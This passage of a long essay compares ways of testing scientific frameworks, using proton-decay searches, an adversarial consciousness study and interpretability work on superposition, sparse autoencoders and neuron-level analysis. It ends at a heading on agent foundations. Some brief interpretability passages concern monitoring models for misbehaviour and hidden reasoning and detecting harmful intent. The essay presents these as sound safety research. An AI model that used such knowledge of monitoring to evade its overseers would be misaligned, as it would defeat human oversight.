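Even together, these results don't yet form a comprehensive theory. Knowing that sharpness settles near 2/η doesn't help calculate the exponent of a scaling law, so by Myrvold's measure the results have little unity. For now, learning mechanics is better described as a research programme than as a unifying framework. The paper's comparisons with physics add little support, because the failed vortex atom theory also used the tools of physics.

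Simon and colleagues answer the complaint that decades of work have produced no theory by arguing that large networks are recent, experiments are now quick and major sciences took decades to develop. This is reasonable, but like Tait's remark about generations of mathematicians, it could excuse failure for a long time. Their reply to the objection that language models are too complicated is better, because theories of small parts already help engineers, as the maximal update parametrisation does. Some people also expect AI to work out the theory first. Simon and colleagues think breakthroughs are more likely to come from people working with AI, but they give little evidence for this forecast. Their argument that people overseeing AI will need a theory they can understand is stronger.

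Others object that the field needs a theory of data instead. Simon and colleagues answer that it needs both and list the structure of natural data among their open problems. That concession matters because a theory that describes only the network and its training can't explain why deep learning works. When Zhang and colleagues changed only the labels, small Inception's test accuracy fell from 86 percent to chance.

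## Agree in advance what would count against it

A framework's supporters can usually find some way to explain a disappointing result once it is in. The seventh check is therefore to agree, before anyone collects data, on what each side predicts, which result would count against the framework, and which auxiliary assumptions its supporters may change afterwards. An auxiliary assumption is an extra claim that connects a framework's core to something people can measure. Physicists and neuroscientists have both run expensive tests of this kind, and the physics results were much easier to interpret.

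### One symmetry for three forces

The strong force binds quarks into protons and neutrons, the weak force causes some kinds of radioactivity, and electromagnetism acts on electric charge. In 1974 Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow proposed that all three are parts of a single symmetry, SU(5), which is visible only at very high energies. This was the first grand unified theory. Castellani and colleagues used the fit between such theories and the known particles as an example of surprise.

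SU(5) also puts quarks in the same groups as lighter particles such as the electron. One group has five members:

| Particle | Electric charge | Weak charge |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-down quark (three varieties) | +1/3 each | 0 |
| Electron | −1 | −1/2 |
| Neutrino | 0 | +1/2 |

The symmetry requires the electric charges in a group to add up to zero, so each anti-down quark must have exactly a third of the electron's charge, with the opposite sign. This helps explain why a proton's charge exactly balances an electron's.

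The same group fixes the weak mixing angle θ, which describes how electromagnetism and the weak force are combined. Without a larger symmetry, the angle could have any value. In SU(5), sin²θ is the sum of the squared weak charges divided by the sum of the squared electric charges:

sin²θ = (1/4 + 1/4) / (3 × 1/9 + 1) = 3/8

This value applies at the energy where the forces merge. Physicists can calculate how the strengths of the forces change with energy, and at the energies of real experiments the prediction falls to about 0.21. Measurements around 1980 were close enough to encourage the theory's supporters.

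The riskier prediction was that protons decay. If quarks and electrons belong to one group, there must be particles that turn one into the other, and these particles would let a proton break up into, for example, a positron and a neutral pion. The proton's lifetime grows as the fourth power of their mass, so a mass ten times larger makes the lifetime 10,000 times longer. Physicists estimated the mass from the energy at which the three forces reach equal strength. By the early 1980s, they expected a lifetime of very roughly 10³⁰ or 10³¹ years.

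### Watching water for decades

Nobody can watch one proton for that long, but a large tank of water contains a great many protons. IMB, the first of the very large detectors, was in a salt mine in Ohio. Its team monitored 3,300 tonnes of water, which held about 1.1 × 10³³ protons. If the proton's lifetime were 10³¹ years, about 24 of them should have decayed in 80 days. In 1983 the team reported that it had seen no decays into a positron and a pion in 80 days of observation.

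Super-Kamiokande, a much larger detector in Japan, continued the search. Shiozawa, Viren and colleagues reported its first limit in *Search for Proton Decay via p → e⁺π⁰* (1998), and *Search for proton decay via p → e⁺π⁰ and p → μ⁺π⁰* (2020) used 22 years of data.

| Result | Water × time (thousand tonne-years) | Decays expected if the lifetime were 10³¹ years | Lower limit on the lifetime (years) |
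|---|---|---|---|
| IMB, 1983 | 0.7 | 24 | 6.5 × 10³¹ |
| Super-Kamiokande, 1998 | 25.5 | 850 | 1.6 × 10³³ |
| Super-Kamiokande, 2020 | 450 | 15,000 | 2.4 × 10³⁴ |

The limits apply to decay into a positron and a neutral pion, and they allow for decays that the detectors would miss. Super-Kamiokande's physicists have since looked for decays that produce two pions, which may be about as common. *Search for proton decay via p → e⁺π⁰π⁰ and p → μ⁺π⁰π⁰* (2026) reports one candidate event for each decay, which is consistent with the expected background.

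The original version of SU(5) is therefore ruled out. Precise measurements of the mixing angle around 1990 also counted against it, giving 0.231 rather than the predicted 0.21. But both predictions assumed that no unknown particles exist between the energies physicists had explored and the energy where the forces merge, so theorists could drop this assumption and keep the symmetry.

Supersymmetric versions do this by giving every known particle a heavier partner. That moves the predicted mixing angle to about 0.23 and raises the merging energy at least tenfold, which makes decay into a positron and a pion too rare for the detectors to have seen. But these versions add another way for protons to decay, and searches for that decay have ruled out much of the simplest supersymmetric version. Accelerator experiments have not yet found the partner particles. Other theories that remain viable add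 different particles to SU(5) or use a larger symmetry called SO(10). Many of them allow a proton lifetime longer than the present limits, so another failure to detect proton decay would count much less against grand unification in general than the first did against SU(5).

An agreement written in 1980 could have dealt with this by letting theorists add particles only if they stated, before the next detector started work, the proton lifetime that each new version of the theory predicted.

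The detectors led to important discoveries anyway. In 1987 IMB and Kamiokande, Super-Kamiokande's predecessor, recorded neutrinos from an exploding star. The main background in the search for proton decay comes from neutrinos produced in the atmosphere, and in 1998 Super-Kamiokande's physicists showed that these change from one type to another as they travel, which means neutrinos have mass. These discoveries don't support SU(5), but they are a good reason for funders to prefer tests whose equipment will be useful whether or not the theory is right.

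### Two theories of consciousness

Global neuronal workspace theory and integrated information theory are two of the most prominent scientific theories of consciousness. According to the first, people become conscious of something when their brain broadcasts information about it across a wide network. The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is especially important in this network. Many local circuits process information unconsciously, but strong enough activity in one of them triggers ignition, a sudden burst of activity throughout the network. For a picture, ignition happens about a quarter of a second after it appears.

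Integrated information theory starts from experience. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) lists five properties that the theory takes to be true of every experience, including that it is unified and has definite contents. The theory translates each property into a requirement on physical systems, and uses a quantity called Φ (phi) to measure how far a system's effects on itself go beyond those of its separate parts.

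Suppose two switches each copy the other's last position. Cutting the connections between them destroys their ability to determine what happens next, so the pair is integrated. If each switch copies only its own last position, separating them changes nothing, and the pair's Φ is zero. In this theory, a system's amount of consciousness is its Φ.

Nobody can calculate Φ for a brain. A group of 300 neurons, each either on or off, has 2³⁰⁰ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Supporters instead argue from anatomy that Φ is probably highest in a "hot zone" towards the back of the cortex.

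### What the two camps agreed to test

In 2018 supporters of both theories met neutral researchers to plan an adversarial collaboration, in which rivals design a study together and say in advance how they would interpret its possible results. The group, called Cogitate, registered its predictions and the criteria by which they would pass or fail. Neutral teams collected and analysed the data. For two of the three recording methods, they developed the analysis on a third of the participants and then ran it on the rest.

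Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues published the results in *Nature* in 2025 as *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. The 256 participants saw faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and watched for a few targets. The researchers used functional MRI, which tracks blood flow, on 120 people and magnetoencephalography, which records the brain's magnetic fields, on 102. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls.

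| Question | Integrated information theory | Global workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Which areas distinguish what people see? | The back of the cortex: it did, for both category and orientation | The prefrontal cortex: it did for category, but barely or not at all for orientation |
| What happens while a picture stays on the screen? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the picture: found at 25 of 657 electrodes | The prefrontal cortex ignites when the picture appears and again when it disappears: none of 655 electrodes showed both |
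| Which areas synchronise? | Areas that recognise faces or objects stay in step with early visual areas: not found | Those areas briefly synchronise with the prefrontal cortex: not found with the registered measure, but found with another |

The most serious failure for workspace theory was the missing ignition at the end. Poor sensitivity is unlikely to explain it, because the same analysis found the predicted pattern at ten electrodes elsewhere, mostly in visual areas, and the prefrontal cortex had responded strongly when the pictures appeared. The most serious failure for integrated information theory was the lack of lasting synchronisation. This result is less certain, because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex.

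It is harder to judge how much the successes count. Almost any theory of vision implies that visual areas distinguish faces from objects, and both camps had agreed that this prediction was not critical for integrated information theory. The theory's second prediction passed although only 8 of 53 face-selective electrodes stayed active for as long as the face was visible. The criteria required only that the pattern occur in the right region, so even a sparse effect was enough.

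Vague wording also weakened the test. In one passage, the published protocol predicts ignition when a picture appears and "possibly also" when it disappears. Suppose workspace supporters had given the second ignition a 90 percent chance and their rivals had given it 30 percent. Its absence would then have favoured the rivals by a factor of seven, because they gave that result a 70 percent chance and the supporters gave it 10 percent. If the supporters had meant 50 percent by "possibly", the factor would have been only 1.4.

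### How both camps read the results

Supporters of integrated information theory accepted that the data did not support their synchronisation prediction. They still concluded that the results favoured their general claim that the back of the cortex is enough for consciousness without the prefrontal cortex.

*GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’* defends the workspace theory by counting the first ignition as a success and objecting that the experiment, which used only clearly visible pictures, could not test the theory's central claims about how conscious and unconscious processing differ. This is a fair point about the study's scope, and it is why the protocol includes a second experiment with pictures that people sometimes fail to notice. But the objection doesn't explain the missing ignition. The reply also gives the predicted time for the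 first ignition as 200 to 800 milliseconds, whereas the *Nature* paper gives 300 to 500. A written agreement lets readers notice such changes.

The dispute became public long before the paper appeared. In September 2023, after the team had presented its results at a conference, 124 researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience (The New York Times, 2025). The letter, quoted in Daily Nous' *The Study of Consciousness, Accusations of Pseudoscience, and Bad Publicity*, objected to tests of "hand-picked auxiliary components" that many other theories share.

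*What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?* (Klincewicz, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) makes the fuller case that integrated information theory's core claims are untestable even in principle, because nobody can compute Φ for a person. According to the theory, simple grids of logic gates would be conscious even when inactive, and no observation could reveal this. Studies do find that brain activity is less complex under anaesthesia than in waking people, but they measure complexity in general rather than Φ, and other theories predict the same difference.

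In *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?*, Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues reply that their theory explains consciousness in objective, testable terms. They see the attack as a sign of crisis in the dominant view, which explains consciousness by the computations a system performs. Liad Mudrik, one of Cogitate's leaders, argued in Scientific American's *Prominent Consciousness Theory Is Slammed as Bogus Science* that the theory is testable because her team had falsified one of its predictions.

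The label "pseudoscience" seems too strong because, as Mudrik says, the theory's supporters took a risk, which pseudoscientists rarely do. But the critics are right that the failed prediction was about the brain areas and signals that supporters had associated with Φ, not Φ itself.

### Did the experiment reach the core?

Ferrante and colleagues largely concede this. They write that the mathematical or computational core of either theory is difficult to test directly, so they tested the proposed biology. They add that theorists could respond to failed predictions by changing the biology and keeping the core. Like the free energy principle, each core needs extra assumptions before an experiment can count against it. Supporters of integrated information theory could decide that the hot zone is somewhere else, or that Φ doesn't require synchronised activity. Workspace theorists could give the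 prefrontal cortex a smaller role, such as broadcasting categories but not details.

SU(5) needed an extra assumption too, but physicists could calculate what followed from it.

| | SU(5) | Integrated information theory | Global workspace theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Three forces share one symmetry | Consciousness is integrated information | Consciousness is the broadcasting of information |
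| Risky prediction | A proton lifetime of roughly 10³⁰ or 10³¹ years | Lasting synchronisation at the back of the cortex | Ignition when a picture disappears |
| Link between them | A calculation that assumes no unknown particles at intermediate energies | A judgement from anatomy about where Φ is highest and how it shows up in recordings | A judgement about where the workspace is and when it updates |
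| What the failure ruled out | The original version | At least one step in the link, if the recordings were adequate | At least one step in the link |

All three theories made predictions that could have failed, but only SU(5)'s prediction followed from its core assumptions. Anyone who accepted the symmetry and the list of particles had to accept the predicted proton lifetime, within the error of the calculation. By contrast, someone can believe that consciousness is integrated information without expecting any particular rhythm in the visual cortex.

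Some experiments could test Φ more directly. In the theory, experience depends on what neurons could do as well as what they are doing, which implies that disabling neurons that were already silent can change a person's experience. Theories based only on the brain's actual activity give no obvious reason to expect this. A test of this prediction would still have to assume that the chosen neurons belong to the conscious part of the brain.

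Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, plan to collect more data like Cogitate's by testing the two theories in monkeys and mice, where researchers can record from single neurons much more easily than in humans. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* argues that Cogitate's main problem was its measurements, partly because other theories share some of the predictions. In that case, more precise recordings will help only if the theories make different predictions about them.

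### A test agreement for a small field

Cogitate took seven years and dozens of researchers, but a small field can copy its most useful parts in a document of two or three pages. Doing so requires one advocate for each side and someone neutral to run the test.

| Item | What to write down | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The exact claim under test, with a date | Supporters of grand unification can always point to another version |
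| Link to the core | Each step from the core to the prediction, marked "derived" or "assumed" | A failure may count only against an assumed step |
| Predictions | A number or range from each side, with a minimum size for the effect | A few electrodes were enough for a pass in Cogitate |
| Probabilities | How likely each side thinks each result is | "Possibly" makes a failure almost harmless |
| Damage | For each result, whether the side would drop the claim, revise it or only lose some confidence | People are more honest about this before they know the result |
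| Permitted changes | Which assumptions each side may revise, and a new prediction it must make if it does | Adding particles to SU(5) should come with a new predicted lifetime |
| Sensitivity | A known effect that the method must detect, and the least data that would make a null result count | Cogitate had few electrodes in the early visual areas |
| Analysis | Who runs it, on which data, and when the method becomes final | Otherwise someone can choose the measure that suits one side |
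| Publication | A promise to publish any result, with a short reply from each side | Readers can compare the replies with the predictions |

If either side can't fill in the second row, both should postpone the experiment and work on the derivation. If both give similar probabilities for every result, they need a different experiment, because this one can't distinguish between their positions.

The agreement should also name a few researchers who belong to neither camp and ask them to record their confidence in each theory before and after the results. The neuroscientist Anil Seth told The New York Times that even when such a project goes well, it can at most be expected to sway people other than the rivals. Keeping these records takes little effort and would show whether the project swayed them.

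## Judging a framework in interpretability: features and superposition

Since 2022 most interpretability research has relied on a framework with two main ideas: a network represents features as directions in its activity, and it represents more features than it has neurons, which is called superposition. Researchers used superposition to explain why single neurons are hard to understand, and they built tools to undo it. In 2026 several groups reported that most neurons in language models are fairly easy to understand, so it is now less clear what those tools were undoing.

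The framework belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of the field that looks for a network's internal mechanisms. A language model turns each piece of text, or token, into a long list of numbers. Each layer reads this list and adds something to it, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. In layers called MLPs, each neuron computes one number, its activation, and adds a fixed vector to the stream in proportion to that number. The framework makes four claims about such networks:

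1. A network represents each feature as a direction in its activity. A stronger feature moves the activity further in that direction, and the effects of several features add up.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which carry out the computation.
3. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things.
4. The cause is superposition, in which features outnumber neurons and have overlapping directions.

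Only the third claim started as an observation. For example, one neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars (Anthropic, 2023). The fourth claim relies on the mathematical principle that a space with many dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than exactly perpendicular ones, but whether a real network uses that room is an empirical question.

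### Three features in two dimensions

A small example shows why superposition could be useful. Suppose a network has two neurons and needs to store three features, each either absent (0) or present (1). It can give them directions 120 degrees apart:

- first feature: (1, 0)
- second feature: (−0.5, 0.87)
- third feature: (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, the network multiplies the activity by that feature's direction, number by number, and adds up the results, which gives their dot product. It then sets any negative total to zero. The dot product of any two of these directions is −0.5, so each feature that is present lowers the readings of the other two by 0.5, an effect called interference.

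| Features present | Raw readings | Readings without negatives | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| First and second | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 3 |

The alternative to superposition is to give two features their own neurons and ignore the third. If each feature is independently present with probability *p*, the average error is *p* this way and 1.5*p*² + 1.5*p*³ with superposition.

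| Chance that each feature is present | Error with superposition | Error when the third feature is ignored |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.00015 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.0165 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 0.56 | 0.5 |

Superposition is better whenever *p* is below about 46 percent, and far better for rare features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Anthropic, 2022) studied this kind of compression in small networks and persuaded many researchers that the same thing happens in large ones. Calculating whether superposition is worthwhile requires knowing how rare the features are. Researchers know this for a toy network, but nobody has a list of the features in a real language model, let alone their frequencies.

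Both neurons in the example are polysemantic, since the first responds to all three features and the second to two of them. But polysemantic neurons don't imply superposition. If a network stores only two features, in the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), both neurons respond to both features, yet the features don't interfere. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes this case and two others in which neurons are polysemantic without superposition. A neuron that responds to cats and cars is therefore weak evidence for the fourth claim.

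### The sparse autoencoder's objective

If features overlap, researchers need a way to separate them. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the first one's activity. It has a dictionary of directions d₁, d₂ and so on, usually many more than the activity has dimensions. For each activity vector x, it calculates a strength fᵢ for every direction, which can't be negative, and uses them to reconstruct the activity:

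x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ dᵢ

Here b is a constant vector. Training adjusts the dictionary, and the rule for calculating the strengths, to minimise:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty on the total strength, which encourages the autoencoder to reconstruct each activity vector from few directions. λ sets how much error is acceptable in exchange for using fewer directions. Each direction must have length 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by doubling a direction's length and halving its strength.

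The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate the strength of features. If a feature's true strength is 1, the autoencoder minimises (1 − f)² + λf, where f is its estimate. The minimum is at f = 1 − λ/2, so when λ is 0.2, the estimate is 0.9. Researchers call this shrinkage, and several later designs correct for it.

### Tracing circuits

The framework's best results come from combining features into circuits. Anthropic (2025) describes a method that first identifies features and then traces how they interact to produce an output. In one example, a Claude model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The researchers found that features for Texas were active at an intermediate step. When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

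This is strong evidence that the model takes an intermediate step, because the researchers had not trained the dictionary to make such swaps work. In causal abstraction, by contrast, researchers often optimise the alignment map for the same swaps they later count as evidence.

But when Anthropic's researchers used the dictionary to replace all the MLP layers of a smaller model, the most likely next token stayed the same for only about half of a varied set of prompts. Ordinary sparse autoencoders had a similar problem. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best available at a single layer usually left a language model no better at predicting text than a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. An explanation in terms of features can be correct about the step it describes and still omit much of what the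 model does.

### Results the framework did not expect

The most basic problem is that researchers have no agreed definition of a feature. If a feature is whatever a network represents as a direction, the claim that networks represent features as directions is true by definition. If it is any property that people find meaningful, many features may have no direction, and a failed search for one could mean that the data were poor, the model was weak or the claim was wrong.

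The features a sparse autoencoder finds also depend on its training objective. Suppose a network represents "animal" and "lion" as perpendicular directions of length 1, and both are active in text about lions. If the autoencoder's dictionary contains these two directions, the sparsity penalty on such text is 2λ. Replacing the "lion" direction with one halfway between the two lets the autoencoder reconstruct the same activity from that direction alone, at a strength of 1.41, which reduces the penalty to 1.41λ. The "animal" direction is then active for other animals but not for lions.

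Researchers call this feature absorption. It is a clear case of false structure, because the penalty creates a strange gap in the animal detector, and someone who inspected the dictionary might look for the gap's cause in the network.

In a larger dictionary, a single feature often splits into several narrower ones, while small dictionaries miss some features altogether. Splitting is harmless if people choose a dictionary for the level of detail they need. It becomes a problem when they treat the entries as the network's basic units, because the number of units would then depend on a setting the researchers chose.

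The framework has also had trouble ruling out models that have learned nothing. When researchers trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights, the usual summary scores often failed to distinguish these models from trained ones. Some features of trained models clearly come from learned computation. The rest may arise because text already has many rare, overlapping properties, which a random network preserves. In that case, an autoencoder might find many interpretable features that describe the text more than the model.

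In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) tested the first claim more directly. He trained a single vector that, when added to a language model's activity at four different strengths, steers the model towards four different tasks. If a direction always stood for one feature, increasing the strength should only have intensified the same effect. He also trained two vectors that each steer towards one task but, when added together, steer towards an unrelated one. Because he searched for these vectors, they show that such cases are possible but not how common they are. Hewitt accepts that simple methods based on directions often work well, but objects to treating the hypothesis as a general truth about networks.

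The result that did most to change opinion came in 2025, when Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in users' messages. Simple classifiers trained directly on a model's activity did better than classifiers that used sparse autoencoder features, even on unfamiliar kinds of message, where the researchers had hoped the features would help. The test somewhat favours the simple classifiers, since the researchers already knew what to look for and had labelled examples. Sparse autoencoders could still be useful for finding things nobody thought to look for, but people had also promoted their features for tasks of this kind.

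### Is this a paradigm in crisis?

Lee Sharkey argued in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025) that the field has had a paradigm all along, inherited from computational neuroscience. Neuroscientists already thought of brains as representing things, often across many neurons at once. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel were essentially searching for the images that most excite a neuron in 1959. Neuroscientists had also used sparse dictionaries since the 1990s, and they called polysemanticity "mixed selectivity".

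Within this paradigm, Sharkey distinguishes two waves. In the first, from about 2012 to 2021, researchers showed that networks contain interpretable structure, until polysemantic neurons became an obstacle. The second began in 2022 with superposition and sparse autoencoders. He thinks problems had built up and Smith and colleagues' results finally pushed it into crisis in 2025, although he also praises that year's circuit-tracing work.

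Others think the field has no adequate paradigm yet. They object that claims such as "features are directions" explain successes afterwards but rarely predict which concepts will have directions. They make an exception for the mathematical description of how a transformer's parts combine, which they consider rigorous but too low-level to answer questions such as whether a model has goals.

Both views fit the history. Sharkey is convincing about where the concepts came from, but borrowing a paradigm doesn't make a field mature. He concedes that computational neuroscience hasn't made much progress with this paradigm, and that interpretability could reasonably be called preparadigmatic if it is seen as a branch of machine learning. Researchers still can't agree on what a feature is or what would count as explaining a network, so the field is still young for the purpose of choosing a framework.

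Two leading teams have changed their priorities. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind say they have moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress by experiment. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic, where the team had aimed to decompose models fully into interpretable components and now gives more weight to work that could help safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so researchers need other ways to notice misbehaviour.

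These decisions don't show that the framework is false, because Anthropic's team is responding partly to problems that would be just as urgent if superposition were true. The shift means that researchers now have to test features against simpler tools on the same tasks, where failures are much harder to explain away.

### Decomposing weights instead of activity

Sharkey's own proposal is parameter decomposition, which divides up the network's weights. It treats the weights as a sum of components, each of which should carry out one mechanism. There are infinitely many ways to write the weights as a sum, so the method looks for components that meet three requirements:

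- they add up to the original weights
- as few as possible are needed for any one input
- each is as simple as possible

A tiny layer that doubles its first input and triples its second can be decomposed in more than one way. One decomposition has a component that doubles the first input and a component that triples the second. Another has a component that passes on the first input unchanged and triples the second, and a component that only passes on the first input unchanged. In each case, the components add up to the original layer. But when the second input is zero, the first decomposition needs one component and the other needs two, so the method selects the first.

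This approach defines a "feature" as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. It also limits how many components researchers can find and how simple those components can be, because they must add up to the network's fixed weights. A sparse autoencoder has no such limit, since its dictionary can always be made larger. Sharkey expects the constraint to prevent splitting and absorption. It also ensures that the components together include every mechanism, although the method may divide the mechanisms badly. These are good theoretical reasons to prefer the approach, but when Sharkey wrote, the methods were not yet robust or scalable enough to show that it solves these problems in practice.

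Researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire have since applied a later version, VPD, to a language model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, points out that VPD found fewer active components in the MLP layers than those layers have neurons. If the components are the real mechanisms, the layers had enough neurons to implement them without superposition. That inference depends on VPD having separated the mechanisms properly, since merging two of them would lower the count.

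### The return to neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (January 2026) that circuits made of MLP neurons are as sparse as circuits made of sparse autoencoder features. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made a verb agree with its subject. If researchers can trace a circuit this small in the original network, they have less reason to train a sparse autoencoder first.

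The strongest criticism of superposition came in October from Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who had helped to establish the idea. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* reconsiders the evidence that first convinced him. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature appeared to spread across unrelated dog neurons, and they concluded that the network was storing the car feature in superposition. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination back out, and that he knows of no other published circuit of this kind. If he is right, an important part of the framework rested on one misread example.

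He also retrained the network with modern architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the last-layer neurons in the original were easy to interpret, compared with 99 to 100 percent in the new versions. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Smaller networks had neurons for broader concepts, such as one for many kinds of car, and did not mix unrelated things. Superposition should cause more mixing when neurons are scarce, so this result counts against it, at least in this network. But InceptionV1 has 1,024 channels in its last layer and only 1,000 categories to recognise, while a language model has to keep track of far more.

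Cammarata's preliminary estimate for language models comes from the open model Qwen3-32B. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. About 90 percent of poles have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI rated only about 1.7 percent of neurons as interpretable. He attributes the change to better tools and newer models.

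Cammarata thinks much of the remaining mixture comes from neurons extending what they already detect. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the original letters. Without this history, the combination would look arbitrary. He warns that the percentages depend on how many weak activations people count and on what they regard as one job.

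A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports more systematic tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that divides most of its neurons into groups called experts and sends each token to only a few of them. Setting the weakest 92.2 percent of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the model's loss by just 2.9 percent. The team also used AI agents to write a short description of each neuron, then gave the descriptions to another model. With them, that model could distinguish passages in which a neuron fired from random text with 95 percent accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, because a description such as "Colorado" rules out most random text. Passages about neighbouring states would be harder. In a more demanding test, the team switched a neuron off and replaced its activations with ones predicted from its description. When the neuron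 was strongly active, this repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they looked at what each neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for a question about a password-cracking tool and for a question about the author of a Gospel. The questions are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds "John", for John the Ripper and for the apostle. The neuron therefore has a single function when judged by its output, even though its inputs make it polysemantic.

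Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or less of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, an output kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

Neurons are also useful in practice. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, the same researchers report that selected neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods do. The neurons detect harmful text better than searches by keyword or similarity, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Smith and colleagues found the same weakness in sparse autoencoder features, but neurons are easier to try because they need no extra training.

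### How clean are the neurons?

The first detailed reply was *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* by inneratom-ai (2026), a group that questions what the sparsity figures mean. They measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep on every token to prevent its loss from rising by more than 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, this share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so it still needed about 20 times as many as the smallest.

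| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The group also found that the model Tigges and colleagues tested looks less sparse when the count includes a set of always-on neurons. The original rule then keeps about 18 percent of the active neurons instead of 7.8 percent.

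Nobody can follow 286,000 neurons for each token without a further way to summarise what they do together. This counts against the hope that understandable neurons make whole models easy to understand, but it doesn't contradict the finding that single neurons are understandable.

### Discoveries and false structure

The new results are about neurons, so superposition may still occur elsewhere in a model. Linsefors thinks that well-trained language models with little spare capacity compress features in the residual stream but not in MLP neurons. She argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. The sizes of real models support her second reason. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, which all write to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions. At most 4,096 of their output vectors can be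 perpendicular to one another, so the rest must overlap.

Many neurons may add the same concept, as several could add "John", so overlap alone doesn't prove that the stream holds more than 4,096 features. But it does make interference a practical problem. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies connections that exist only because features share a small space and that are useless or harmful to the model. The products of −0.5 in the three-feature example are such connections. Anyone who reads a circuit from the weights alone could mistake them for part of the computation, even if the meaning of every neuron were clear.

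| Part of the framework | Best evidence for it | Main doubt | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks contain many directions that people can interpret and use | Replacing Texas with California changes the answer as predicted | Hewitt's vectors change meaning with strength | A discovery, but not a general law |
| Circuits explain particular outputs | The same swap, and small circuits made of neurons | They leave out much of what a model does | A discovery |
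| Features overlap in the residual stream | Far more neurons than dimensions | Nobody can count the features | Probably true |
| MLP neurons mix unrelated features | Neurons that fire on unrelated inputs | Cammarata's retrained networks, and Shone and Dunlap's outputs | Probably false structure for most neurons |
| Dictionary entries are a network's basic units | Many are easy to interpret | Absorption, splitting and random networks | Mostly false structure |

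The fourth judgement is the least secure, because it depends on whether people think two things are related. Someone who knows that "iy" became "do it yourself" will call the neuron coherent, and a clever labeller could probably invent a similar connection for many arbitrary pairs. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test the 90 percent figure. Before it starts, both sides could agree on which weak activations count and add some fake neurons, each combining the strongest examples from two randomly chosen real ones. If labellers find one main function in 90 percent of the real neurons and 10 percent of the fakes, Cammarata is right about most neurons. If they find one in 80 percent of the fakes, his figure mostly measures people's ability to find connections.

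## Judging mathematical programmes in agent foundations

Researchers in agent foundations want to understand highly capable agents that nobody has built, so they usually can't download a model and check their claims, as anyone can with a claim about the neurons in a neural network. Their theorems could all be correct and still not apply to the systems that eventually appear. Until those systems exist, someone judging a programme can ask what problem it has removed, what it assumes, whether outsiders have used its results, and what evidence would count against it.

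### The argument for theory before experiment

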